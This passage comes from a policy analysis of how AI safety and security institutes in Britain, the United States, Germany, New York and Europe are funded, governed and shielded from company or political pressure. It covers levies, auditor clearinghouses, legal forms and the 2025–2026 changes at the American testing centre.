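A pooled fund guards well against donors paying only for research that suits them, because companies pay into one pot and people without ties to them choose the projects. The Alignment Project comes close to this, since UK AISI and expert reviewers assessed the applications.

It does less to reduce the risk that a donor will leave. A company that dislikes the fund's direction can decline to pay next year, and the people running the fund know that. Donors could commit their money irrevocably for five years, in cash, before anyone announces the topics. The fund could also cap each company's share at 10% of the total, which would limit the damage from losing one.

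A levy would make AI companies' contributions compulsory. If companies with combined annual revenue of $100 billion had to pay 0.1% of it, the levy would raise $100 million a year, the amount Obernolte thinks CAISI needs. No company could withdraw its share because of an unfavorable report, and the funding would grow with the industry the institute has to test.

A levy needs a law, and companies will lobby over the rate. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992, but Congress must renew the fees every five years, after the regulator negotiates with the industry. A permanent rate would give companies fewer chances to bargain. Politicians could still divert the money or cut the institute's share, so a levy protects the institute from companies better than from politicians.

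Institutes that test particular companies' models should probably refuse voluntary donations from those companies and rely on taxes or a levy. They can still accept free use of a model during a test, because testers need that access anyway. Pooled donations make more sense for basic research, where a donor has less to gain from any one result.

### Cooling-off periods

Cooling-off periods could reduce the influence of future job prospects, but a long one might stop people from joining. A researcher who already gives up half her potential salary may not accept a two-year ban on returning to industry. Her skills might also be out of date by the time the ban ends, because the field changes so fast.

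A paid waiting period would be fairer, and would stop researchers from going straight from writing a report on a company to working for it. If ten UK AISI researchers left for companies each year and each received six months' pay at the top salary of £145,000, the cost would be £725,000, or just over 1% of the institute's estimated budget. The waiting period could apply only to companies whose models the researcher had tested in the previous year.

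Conflicts of interest are easier to manage for new arrivals from AI companies. A former OpenAI employee could spend the first year testing only Anthropic's and Google's models. This works at an institute with 100 technical staff, but a team of five might have nobody else who could test OpenAI's models.

### An evaluation clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a way to pay private auditors without letting companies choose them. Companies that opt in would pay fees to a federal clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would set minimum standards for auditors, accredit those that meet them, and assign one to each audit.

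The main benefit of having the clearinghouse assign the work is that auditors would gain no extra contracts by being lenient towards one company. This would go further than the accounting system the proposal cites as a model, where an independent board oversees the auditors but listed companies still choose their own.

Joining the clearinghouse would be voluntary, which is a weakness. A company that expects a bad result could stay out, and one that gets a bad result could leave. If five companies each paid $10 million and one left, the clearinghouse would lose a fifth of its income, so even a neutral administrator would have a reason to keep every member reasonably happy. Government buyers, insurers or hospitals could change this by refusing to use models without an assigned audit. A company would then lose sales by leaving, and the fee would work much more like a levy.

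The clearinghouse would not replace a public research institute. It would spend most of its money on audits of particular systems, and an auditor paid per job has little reason to spend seven years on interpretability. The clearinghouse could do some of an institute's routine testing, while the institute developed the methods and checked a sample of the auditors' work.

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose outside auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. Yet they would put the clearinghouse under direct government oversight. An administration that controlled the clearinghouse's leadership could use the accreditation rules to favour lenient auditors. Companies that persuaded the White House to do this could get lenient auditors even without choosing their own.

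## Legal forms and governing boards

The legal form of a clearinghouse or research institute affects how easily an administration can put lenient people in charge of it. Legal forms differ in who appoints the head, who sets the budget and for how long, who can change the mandate, who decides pay, and whether companies have a vote.

| Form | Who appoints the head | Who sets the budget | Who can change the mandate | Who sets pay | Do companies vote? |
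|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry directorate (UK AISI) | Government | Government, often for several years | Ministers | Civil service, with exceptions | No |
| Unit inside an agency (CAISSI) | Commerce Department, under the president | Congress, yearly | Commerce secretary | Federal pay rules | No |
| Virtual institute (Germany now) | Not settled | Parliament, yearly | Government | Public-service pay rules | No |
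| State-owned company (proposed for Germany) | Government, as owner | Parliament, yearly | Government, as owner | The company, if the law allows | No |
| EU Joint Undertaking | Its governing board | Board, within the EU's seven-year budget | National ministers, on a Commission proposal | Usually EU staff rules | In some cases |
| Treaty organisation (CERN) | Council of member states | Council, with compulsory contributions | All member states together | Council | No |
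| University centre (New York) | Governor announced the interim heads | State and donors | State and university | Universities | Unclear |

### Institutes inside a government

UK AISI is a directorate within a government department. It has no legal protection from ministers, who can move it, give it new priorities or merge it with another team without a new law. There is no outside board between ministers and the director, and companies have no vote in how the institute is run.

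This form helped the institute grow quickly. CFG, the think tank behind the CERN for AI plan, admires UK AISI as a start-up within government and contrasts it with the EU's AI Office, which has struggled to attract well-known leaders and technical staff. Closeness to ministers also brings influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so a worrying test result can reach the top of government in a day. The drawback is that the same person helps run the tests and advises a politician who must deal with the results.

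Britain has used a stronger legal form for another research body, the funder ARIA. The 2022 act that created ARIA stops ministers from dissolving it in its first ten years, but also exempts it from freedom of information law. A similar act could give UK AISI the same protection from dissolution while keeping it subject to that law.

CAISI is further from the top of government than UK AISI. It is a unit of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, and no statute describes its job. The commerce secretary can change its name, tasks and leader. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the centre's previous director left in July 2026 after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been the centre's acting head since then.

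Congress sets the centre's budget one year at a time. According to Transformer, the centre has about $15 million this year, but only $10 million is its normal budget. The rest is half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. A loan is a poor way to pay for research that may take seven years, because it adds a debt without securing any money for the later years.

### What the American bills would protect

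The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the centre its own statute. Jay Obernolte and four colleagues introduced it on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to none. Members expanded the centre's tasks to include interpretability research, standards for AI agents and a study of how far AI is automating AI research. The bill also orders a study of whether the centre should leave NIST.

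The US Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, from Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would keep the centre inside NIST. The bill sets out 17 functions, from examining safeguards against chemical and nuclear threats to listing occupations that need AI training. The functions include tools for assessing reliability, but not interpretability. If the centre divided its $10 million equally among the 17, each would get less than $600,000, enough for two or three specialists. A NIST director who disliked one of the functions could underfund it and still claim to be obeying the law.

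Either bill would stop a president from abolishing the centre by order. Transformer expects a statute to insulate the centre from political influence and make it more stable, which could help it recruit. The added stability seems likely, but the insulation would be limited. The Senate bill has no rule on who appoints the centre's head or the grounds for dismissal. It doesn't require the centre to publish its tests of particular models, and it gives NIST no new enforcement powers. As Transformer notes, neither federal officials nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to the centre.

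If the Senate bill became law, a later administration that disliked a report on an American company's model could replace the centre's head, leave vacancies unfilled, ask Congress for very little money and keep the report private. It could do all of this without closing the centre or breaking the statute.

The Senate bill has more precise protections for company information. A company that gives the centre information decides which parts are confidential. Those parts are exempt from freedom of information law, and only the company and the centre may see them. NIST's director may release combined information from several companies with their names removed.

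If test results count as a company's confidential content, the company could suppress a bad result by labelling it confidential, and the public might learn only that one of several unnamed models had failed. Otherwise, the centre could publish its findings and leave out the trade secrets. Congress could settle the question with one sentence stating that results belong to the centre.

The confidentiality clause might also help the centre's staff resist political pressure. If a White House office asked for a company's confidential material, it would have no right to it, so the staff would have legal grounds to refuse. But the same clause could stop them from showing that material to weapons experts in another agency, who might be the only people able to judge how dangerous it was.

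Companies would have no vote under the Senate bill, but they would have regular contact with the centre's managers because NIST's director would have to consult a consortium of companies, universities, federal laboratories and civil society groups at least every three months. A large company can send a specialist to every meeting, while a small charity may have to choose which ones to attend.

A more ambitious draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would make the centre more like a regulator. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed auditor, and the centre to certify the auditors. Transformer reports that the draft would also move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would authorise $100 million. Companies would not have to follow their auditors' advice.

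Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department exists mainly to promote economic growth. The move might reduce the conflict with commercial interests, but it would add little political independence, since the president chooses the heads of those departments too.

The large draft had little chance in this Congress, mainly because most Democrats thought its override of many state AI laws was too broad. The House bill made more progress and won committee approval, but both chambers must still pass the same text and the president must sign it. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

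### Germany's virtual institute and the company proposal

Germany started with the form that was quickest to set up. Its AI Safety and Security Institute uses staff at two existing authorities. They were already at work by early August 2026, and the government formally announced the institute on 31 August. According to Invest in Berlin, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles cybersecurity and the Federal Network Agency covers safety more broadly. Together they examine leading models for cyber risks and, increasingly, for the danger of people losing control of powerful systems.

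A virtual institute needs no new law, building or payroll, but it has little power to keep its staff. If the BSI faces a wave of cyberattacks, its managers can reassign their AI testers to the emergency, and the institute will shrink without anyone deciding to cut it.

Both host authorities also enforce rules, so companies may hesitate to confide in them. According to Pralle and colleagues, the BSI has since clarified that the institute will not do regulatory work, but companies would find this easier to believe if the institute were a separate organisation.

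In its planned second phase, the institute would assess the opportunities of advanced AI as well as the risks, and pass security findings to businesses and civil society. That wider mandate could be useful, but a minister who wants good news about AI would find it easier to ask for a report on opportunities than to suppress one on risks.

Several groups want the institute to become a GmbH, a German limited company, with the federal government as its only owner. Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, wants the cabinet to found the company soon. Kira (2025), a nonprofit that studies AI risks, recommends the same form for an independent scientific institute that would eventually get access to classified information.

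The main attraction is pay. German budget rules generally bar a body funded mainly by the federal government from paying its staff more than comparable federal employees. Changing the legal form does not remove this limit, so both groups also ask for an exemption.

SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, shows why public AI institutes need a special law as well as a company structure. It was founded in 2019 as a federally owned limited company (GmbH), but according to CFG, bureaucratic and financial rules held it back until Germany passed the SPRIND Freedom Act in 2023. An AI institute founded as a GmbH without such a law could face the same constraints in its early years.

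A GmbH would give the institute only limited protection from political control. The government would be the sole owner, and under German company law owners can give the managing directors binding instructions and can normally dismiss them at any time. The company's articles could allow dismissal only for serious misconduct and let a supervisory board that includes scientists appoint the head. But the government could later rewrite the articles without the public vote in parliament that changing a statute requires.

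### New York's university centre

In January 2026, the State University of New York (SUNY, 2026) announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research, hosted at its Binghamton campus. Donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, gave $30 million, and the state added $25 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul launched the centre's research programme on 10 November. SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) lists basic research and independent tests of frontier models among the programme's tasks. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University are interim co-directors and will bring together more than 80 researchers from across the state.

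This form protects scientists fairly well. Both directors have posts at private universities, so the governor could remove them from the centre but not from their main jobs. The researchers are used to choosing what they publish, and many would protest if an official tried to stop them. Universities can also pay leading professors more than a ministry usually pays its staff.

The centre itself is less protected. The governor appoints most of SUNY's trustees, and the directors are to assemble their team "at the Governor's direction". Hochul presented the launch as part of "holding big tech accountable". Political pressure can push an institute to criticise companies as well as to go easy on them, and a governor who has promised to be tough on companies may prefer a damning report. An institute therefore needs to be free to report that a model passed, even when that result is politically unwelcome.

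Private donors supplied about 55% of the first $55 million, so by that measure the centre is not yet mainly publicly funded. Its computing comes from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state, universities and donors. Secunda also chairs Empire AI's board, according to CNYBJ, a central New York business newspaper. Bloomberg doesn't compete with OpenAI or Anthropic to build frontier models, so his gift creates less of a conflict than one from either company would. The centre would still be in a difficult position if it fell out with him, although Empire AI's board also has members from the state and the universities, which limits any one person's control over the computers.

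### Joint Undertakings and treaties

Several countries can protect an institute from any one of their governments by sharing control of it. Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to create a Joint Undertaking, a separate legal body for research that can combine public and private money. National ministers adopt its founding regulation on a proposal from the European Commission, and no single minister can change the mandate alone because doing so requires amending that regulation.

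CFG asked The Good Lobby, a nonprofit, to compare six existing models for a CERN for AI, including CERN itself, the European Research Council and Imec, a Belgian research centre. The Good Lobby preferred a Joint Undertaking, provided its founders adapted the form. A Joint Undertaking can take money from companies as well as governments, sell products, admit countries outside the EU and share profits among its members.

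EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys Europe's supercomputers, is CFG's main example. CFG praises it for becoming operational ten months after the Commission proposed it. That is a little generous, because the Commission ran it until September 2020, almost two years after its legal creation. EuroHPC also had trouble hiring. The European Court of Auditors, which CFG cites, found that it had recruited only 21 additional people in 2023, for a total of 36. CFG traces EuroHPC's administrative problems to unclear governance, so it wants the founding rules of a CERN for AI to state which hiring decisions belong to the board and which to the executive director. It also wants to avoid the restrictive hiring conditions that EuroHPC chose.

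Some Joint Undertakings have entirely public boards while others include private members, according to CFG, so the legal form alone does not determine whether companies vote. In the EU's partnership for health research, industry associations hold half the votes. Founders who want to keep companies off the board of an AI laboratory would have to write that into the regulation. They would also have to resist later requests for changes from companies that had become major funders.

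CERN was established by a treaty that can be amended only if all member states accept the change, so no minister can alter it alone. Each member state has one vote on the Council, which appoints the director-general and approves the budget. The treaty also bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. UK AISI and CAISSI have nothing comparable.

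An AI institute could not copy the clause unchanged, because some of its results could help someone build a weapon. But a treaty could require publication after a fixed delay, say six months, unless whoever wanted to keep a particular detail secret convinced a panel of independent scientists that it was dangerous.

A treaty has two weaknesses: it is slow to set up, and countries can leave it. Almost five years passed between the first public proposal for a European physics laboratory, in December 1949, and the day the CERN convention took effect. Spain withdrew from CERN in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. CFG mentions that CERN's members committed themselves for at least seven years, but that period began in 1954, so a member can now leave at fairly short notice. An AI laboratory that copied the convention would need a new minimum period to protect its research programmes.

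### How CERN for AI would be governed

Under CFG's plan for governing a CERN for AI, the highest body would be a Member Representative Board, made up of political representatives of the member countries. CFG considered scientists, business leaders and EU officials for this role and rejected them. It argues that AI is already a matter of power between states, so governments would try to influence a supposedly neutral board covertly. In its view, it is better to give governments seats on the board, where the public can see them and hold them responsible.

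The board would set strategy, and the laboratory's leaders would run everything else. Programme directors would report directly to those leaders. CFG's model is the European Space Agency (ESA), where a council of member states sets the direction and a director-general manages the work. CFG hopes this structure would prevent the political interference it sees at the European Innovation Council and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

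Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians. They would report directly to the Member Representative Board, so the laboratory's managers could not filter their advice:

- The Mission Alignment Board would check whether the laboratory was still doing what its founders intended. It would also draft a plan for changing the laboratory's own governance, with triggers agreed in advance. If a model became good enough at hacking, for example, the plan might require security clearances for everyone who worked on it.
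- The Scaling and Deployment Board would deal with large models and their release. It would help the leaders write a safety framework that set stricter rules as models passed certain thresholds, and then check with the director of security that staff followed it.

The politicians would have the final say on both documents. Companies could advise but not vote.

CFG's other main safeguard is openness. It wants protection for whistleblowers, public safety assessments, and disclosure of what models can do, including while they are in training. A team that hid information without a clear security reason could lose its programme. CFG also warns against the kind of openness found in many public bodies, which can account for small expenses such as train tickets but can't explain why they began a programme.

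The founding members would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, plus the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Important decisions could require a large majority both of all full members and of the founders, though CFG leaves the exact figure open. If all 33 of these countries joined, another 12 followed later, and the threshold was two-thirds, a proposal would need the support of 30 of the 45 members and 22 of the 33 founders. Twelve founders could then block a change that the other 33 members supported. This would protect the mission from being changed by later members, but it would also make a bad founding decision hard to correct.

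Strategy and management are harder to separate in practice than on paper. A minister who can't order the laboratory to fund a battery project in Bavaria can still vote for a strategy that puts batteries first. ESA is also an awkward model, because it awards contracts in each member country roughly in proportion to what that country pays, which is close to the favouritism CFG wants to avoid. But governments know that their own industries will benefit under this rule, and that has helped to keep them paying. A laboratory that offered them no such return might struggle to raise €30 billion.

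CFG partly accepts this trade. It would spread its less sensitive programmes across partner institutions in different countries, so that more members had some of the money spent at home. The leaders would still need to choose partners on scientific grounds and publish their reasons when they chose one country's laboratory over another's.

### Company money without company votes

CFG wants the laboratory under public control to avoid "the pitfalls of private interest capture". Yet its funding plan gives companies several ways to influence the laboratory without a board seat. They could fund particular programmes, or lend them staff and data, in return for part of the intellectual property. Chip makers and drug companies might invest at the start. The laboratory would also license its models and rent out spare computing power.

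A company can change a public laboratory's research without casting a vote. For example, a programme director might have €40 million of public money and two good plans. One is to study how language models store false beliefs, which no company will sponsor. The other is to design new medicines, and a drug company will add €40 million for a share of the patents. An honest director might choose the medicine programme because it could be twice as large for the same public money.

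CFG's rule that foundational research should get at least 25% of spending would help only if company money counted as part of that spending. Suppose a laboratory has €100 million in public money and spends €25 million of it on foundational work. If companies add €50 million to the applied programmes, the foundational share falls to about 17%. The laboratory would have to move €12.5 million from applied to foundational work to restore the share to 25%. Staff and data that companies lend may not appear in the budget, so someone would have to estimate their value.

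The licensing plan creates a different conflict. CFG suggests that the laboratory give away its early models. Once models became too dangerous to give away, it would license their weights to approved companies in exchange for programme funding. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and sell access through its own product team. These sales might bring in more money than the programmes cost.

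Restricting dangerous models is sensible, but under this plan the laboratory would earn income from models judged too dangerous to give away, unless they were judged too dangerous even to sell. The member countries, which approve the safety framework, might share the profits. The laboratory would then have much the same incentives as a commercial lab, with governments as its shareholders.

None of this means that a CERN for AI should refuse all company money. CFG has a fair point that European research often fails to reach the market, and companies know things about hospitals, factories and power grids that a laboratory needs to learn. The founders could reduce the conflicts with a few rules:

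- The leaders choose programmes before any company offers to pay for them.
- No company pays for more than a fixed share of a programme, perhaps 20%.
- Income from licences goes into a common fund, so a programme gains nothing by producing a profitable model.
- The experts who judge whether a model is safe to release have no ties to its buyers, and the politicians publish their reasons if they overrule them.

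Such rules would reduce the laboratory's income, since a drug company, for example, might pay much less if it couldn't help choose the topic. CFG proposes that most of the early funding come from secure commitments made at the start, mainly by the EU and its member countries. With that funding, the laboratory could afford to turn down a sponsor. If governments paid only half of what CFG asks, the laboratory's leaders would have to look for companies to fill the gap, and the rule against company votes would protect it much less.

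### What Europe built

In November 2025 the European Commission launched the pilot phase of RAISE, its virtual AI institute, with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. That is about a third of 1% of what CFG wanted for the first three years. The whole sum would buy about 1,300 advanced chips at €80,000 each.

The Commission argues that Europe already has good scientists, supercomputers and data, but that they are scattered across many countries and institutions. Connecting them in a network should be quicker and cheaper than building a new laboratory, and it avoids a long argument about which country would host the laboratory.

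Critics say that RAISE is neither focused nor comparable to CERN. They are right that it does not match CERN in size, and its lack of focus is plain from its purpose, which covers both research on AI itself and the use of AI in every other science. In its blueprint, published before the pilot, CFG made a similar complaint about the EU's AI factories, which give start-ups and academics access to computing. CFG thought the factories were useful but too dispersed, with neither a targeted research strategy nor governance suited to very capable systems.

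A network of institutes can do some kinds of AI research but not others. Physicists needed one site for CERN because they could not split a particle accelerator among 12 countries. An interpretability researcher in Lisbon can use chips in Finland, and a statistician studying rare failures may need no special building. Training a frontier model is harder to distribute because it takes very many closely connected chips and a secure place to keep the weights. Even CFG would leave much of its less sensitive research to a network of partners, and RAISE could grow into that part of a CERN for AI.

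RAISE would need a firmer legal footing to support long-term research. As a pilot within Horizon Europe, it depends on Commission officials for its priorities and on a research budget that ends in 2027. A five-year interpretability project that began today would outlast that budget by about four years.

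## Political control of mandates, leaders and publication

Commission officials can change RAISE's priorities without closing it, and national governments have the same power over their own institutes. Between June 2025 and November 2026, for example, the Trump administration renamed the American centre that is now CAISSI, rewrote its mission, replaced its head, stopped its reports and began to move its reporting line, all without a vote in Congress.

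### A new mission for the American centre

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he said people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

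Under its new mission, the centre became industry's main contact point in government and was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Staff could still study more speculative dangers, but a manager who wanted to drop that work could now cite the mission.

In March 2026 NIST (2026) showed its advisory committee five focus areas for the centre. They were the spread of AI through the American economy, an international environment that favours American AI, competition with China, the secure use of American AI, and the protection of American AI from adversaries. None of them was about finding out whether American models are safe.

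The same slides describe tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, research on how attackers hijack AI agents, and a task force of security agencies that the centre chairs. So the centre's staff were still doing much of what a safety institute does, with a different justification. In its AI plan, the White House affected the content of NIST's work more directly by telling the agency to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

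Some supporters of AI oversight liked the new mission. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the group's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the focus on security vulnerabilities and model evaluation but worried that the centre might not have enough money and authority.

### A director chosen and dropped within days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. Within days the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term.

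Accounts of the change differ. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's milder version, that Burns was still in the onboarding process when the department decided on someone else.

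The claim about motive comes from unnamed sources, but it is plausible because the administration had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models.

Burns's ties to Anthropic, his old employer, could also have been a legitimate concern, since he would have overseen tests of its models. The usual remedy is to keep a new official out of such matters for a year. The administration seems to have tolerated similar ties to OpenAI, since the centre's head of AI safety, according to Transformer, is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment. If the press reports are right, the objection to Burns was about Anthropic in particular.

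Fall resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that his appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. Sixteen weeks later, Arvind Raman, who had taken over NIST only on 30 June, was still filling in as director. Someone doing two jobs, one of them new, has little time to defend the centre in a dispute with the White House, even if nobody intended this.

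### The halt to public reports

In June 2026, while Fall was still director, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this from the Wall Street Journal, which cited unnamed sources. The pause was to last while the government implemented Trump's June order on advanced AI, and came amid concern that models like Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre would keep testing and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

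The centre still published some research, so ABC News's later description of it as having stopped is too broad. On 17 July it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and six days later it released a joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3, another Chinese model. NIST's news list also includes a later item on GLM-5.3, guidance on responding to incidents, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

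The list shows few assessments of American models before the halt and none since, so the halt seems to have made an existing imbalance official. As far as its short entries show, the last full assessment of a particular American model was a joint test with the British in late 2024, under President Biden.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that the best American models are better at hacking than Kimi K3, but not how well the American models' safeguards work. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

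Accurate reports can still mislead if the centre publishes only some of its results. Suppose it tests ten American and ten Chinese models, and three in each group help with a cyberattack. If it publishes only the Chinese results, the public record contains three failures by Chinese models and none by American ones.

The security argument for the halt has some force, because criminals can use a high score for hacking to choose which model to try. But the Kimi K3 report provided that information four days before the deadline the model's maker had set for releasing the weights. Criminals can run an open-weight model unmonitored, whereas the maker of a closed model can block their accounts.

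A better reason to treat the two groups differently is that the centre can tell an American company about a fault privately and the company can fix it, while a public warning may be the only way to reach people using a Chinese open-weight model. That would justify delaying a report on an American model until the company had fixed the fault, but not withholding it permanently.

The halt has also let Anthropic describe the centre's findings about Anthropic's models. After the government lifted export controls on its new models, the company announced that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", as quoted by Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The researchers may well have agreed, but without a report from the centre, the public had only Anthropic's account.

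### Questions from Congress

The first objection came from Ted Budd, a senator from the president's own Republican Party, who wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, on 26 June. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), which his office released, Budd accepted that the National Security Agency should run classified tests, but asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He also praised the centre's reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models.

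Five Democratic senators followed on 3 August with the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, which criticised decisions made in private. On 12 June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, after private negotiations. The senators asked which agencies and officials judge a model's risks, what part the centre plays, and whether independent experts could take part.

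Ten days later, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to justify the departures of both directors and the block on reports. He also asked about a missing web page that had described the centre's testing agreements. Transformer reported that the department took the page down in May without explanation.

The White House's AI plan told the centre to test Chinese models for propaganda and censorship and, where appropriate, to publish the results. Khanna cited press reports that the centre had stopped publishing them. A wish to protect American companies doesn't easily explain this, because the findings would have helped those companies sell against Chinese rivals. A security rule applied too broadly could explain it, as could a staff shortage.

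Letters from individual members of Congress don't compel a reply. Committees can issue subpoenas, but the majority party normally controls that power, and Khanna was in the minority. Congress has more leverage through the centre's budget and the bills to write the centre into law, which a majority could use to add a duty to publish.

### The ban on political interference

On 19 August the Commerce Department revised the scientific integrity policy that covers all its agencies, including NIST. It did not announce the change. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) compares the new text with the January 2025 version.

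The old policy promised that findings "are not suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes". It banned interference in data collection and analysis without a scientific reason, and provided for independent review. The revision omits all of this and no longer lists protection from inappropriate influence as a hallmark of scientific integrity. Nancy Potok, a former deputy director of the Census Bureau, called the revision "a major change that eliminates the guardrails".

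The revision is dated the day after the bureau published an unusual report on voting by non-citizens, and nothing links the revision to the AI centre. The old policy was in force in June and did not prevent the halt to the centre's reports. Officials could say their purpose was security, not politics, and outsiders could not disprove this.

The old wording at least gave researchers something to cite in a complaint. Statisticians at the Census Bureau still have a separate federal regulation that requires impartial data free of undue influence, but it does not cover the AI centre, which is not a statistical agency. The centre's staff depended more on the department's policy, which the department could rewrite at any time.

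### Another name and a line to the White House

On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre then took its present name. Unlike the first renaming, which came with a new mission, this second one has changed very little so far. NIST kept almost the same mission, with "SI" in place of "AI".

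A change in who supervises the centre could have larger effects. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed The Information's report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Information also reported that, six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to manage the centre jointly. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The plan fits the informal reporting lines that two former officials described to the Associated Press in November.

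If both reports are right, the people who run the tests answer to one of the officials who reportedly stopped them from publishing. An informal arrangement is also hard to check. Raman is still formally the acting director, so a congressional committee might question him about a decision that Cairncross made.

### From safety to security in Britain

Britain was the first country to drop "safety" from its institute's name. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a new team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, and some observers saw the new name as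 a gesture to the US government.

The institute's publications suggest a smaller change than the announcement did.

| Subject | Before February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tests of leading models in May 2024 | More tests and a larger programme |
| Chemical and biological dangers | Tests in May 2024 | Still a separate team in late 2026 |
| AI agents and loss of control | Tests of agents in May 2024 | Research on control and alignment |
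| Crime | Part of wider work on misuse | A team with the Home Office |
| Effects on society | Call for grant proposals in 2024 | Grants, and research on emotional and economic effects |
| Bias | A 2024 test of career advice | No longer a focus |

UK AISI was already testing for most of the security risks in May 2024, nine months before it was renamed the AI Security Institute. It also continued its work on society after the change, and its review of 2025 described a partnership with Google DeepMind that covered the effects of AI on people's emotions and on the economy. The clearest loss is its work on bias, which ministers have since ruled out as a focus. In early 2024, the institute had reported that a model's career advice varied with a young person's social background.

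Publications are slow to reflect a change like this. The institute announced 20 grants on society's resilience in April 2025, but it had invited the proposals the previous autumn. A project that managers dropped before it began would not appear in the publication record.

The British and American institutes have diverged most in what they publish. The UK's AI Security Institute still names American companies' models in unfavourable reports, including its account of one of its own cyber tests that went wrong. No statute protects either institute, so the difference comes from the two governments' choices.

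### Pressure on a separate charity

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has more legal protection than UK AISI. Five universities and a public research council founded it as a charity in 2015. Its trustees appoint the chief executive, and charity law requires them to pursue the charity's purposes even if a minister would prefer otherwise. But the state provides most of its core funding, and in 2024 promised it £100 million over five years.

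In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the Turing's chair, Doug Gurr, asking the institute to put defence, national security and Britain's own AI capabilities first. He suggested that it might need leaders with a background suited to this work, and said the government could review its long-term funding the next year. In August some staff complained to the Charity Commission, warning that the threat to the institute's funding could make it collapse. In September the chief executive, Jean Innes, announced that she would step down.

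Kyle had no power to dismiss Innes, but a letter mentioning both leadership and money could have much the same effect. It is not certain that it did, because staff had already declared a lack of confidence in the leadership in December 2024, during a painful reorganisation, and critics had long complained that the institute did too little on large language models. A government that pays for research can fairly ask for better results. But if the institute had had several large funders, the trustees could have treated the letter as advice and rejected some of it.

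### An American research office outside AI

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to keep many of its scientists in an Office of Research and Development, separate from the officials who wrote its rules. The office had about 1,500 staff at the start of 2025. That July, the EPA announced that it would close the office and create a smaller one for applied science under the agency's head. It moved some of the scientists into the offices that regulate chemicals, air and water. The EPA did not need a new law to make these changes, which it said would tie research more closely to its legal duties.

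One of the research office's programmes estimated how toxic particular chemicals are, and the chemical industry had objected to it for years. In January 2025 industry groups asked the EPA's incoming head to stop using the programme's assessments. Delay can keep findings from the public without anyone falsifying them, as happened with the programme's assessment of formaldehyde. In January 2018 Scott Pruitt, who then ran the agency, told senators that he understood the draft to be complete. The agency published it more than four years later, in April 2022, under the next president. The final version, published in 2024, concluded that formaldehyde causes cancer.

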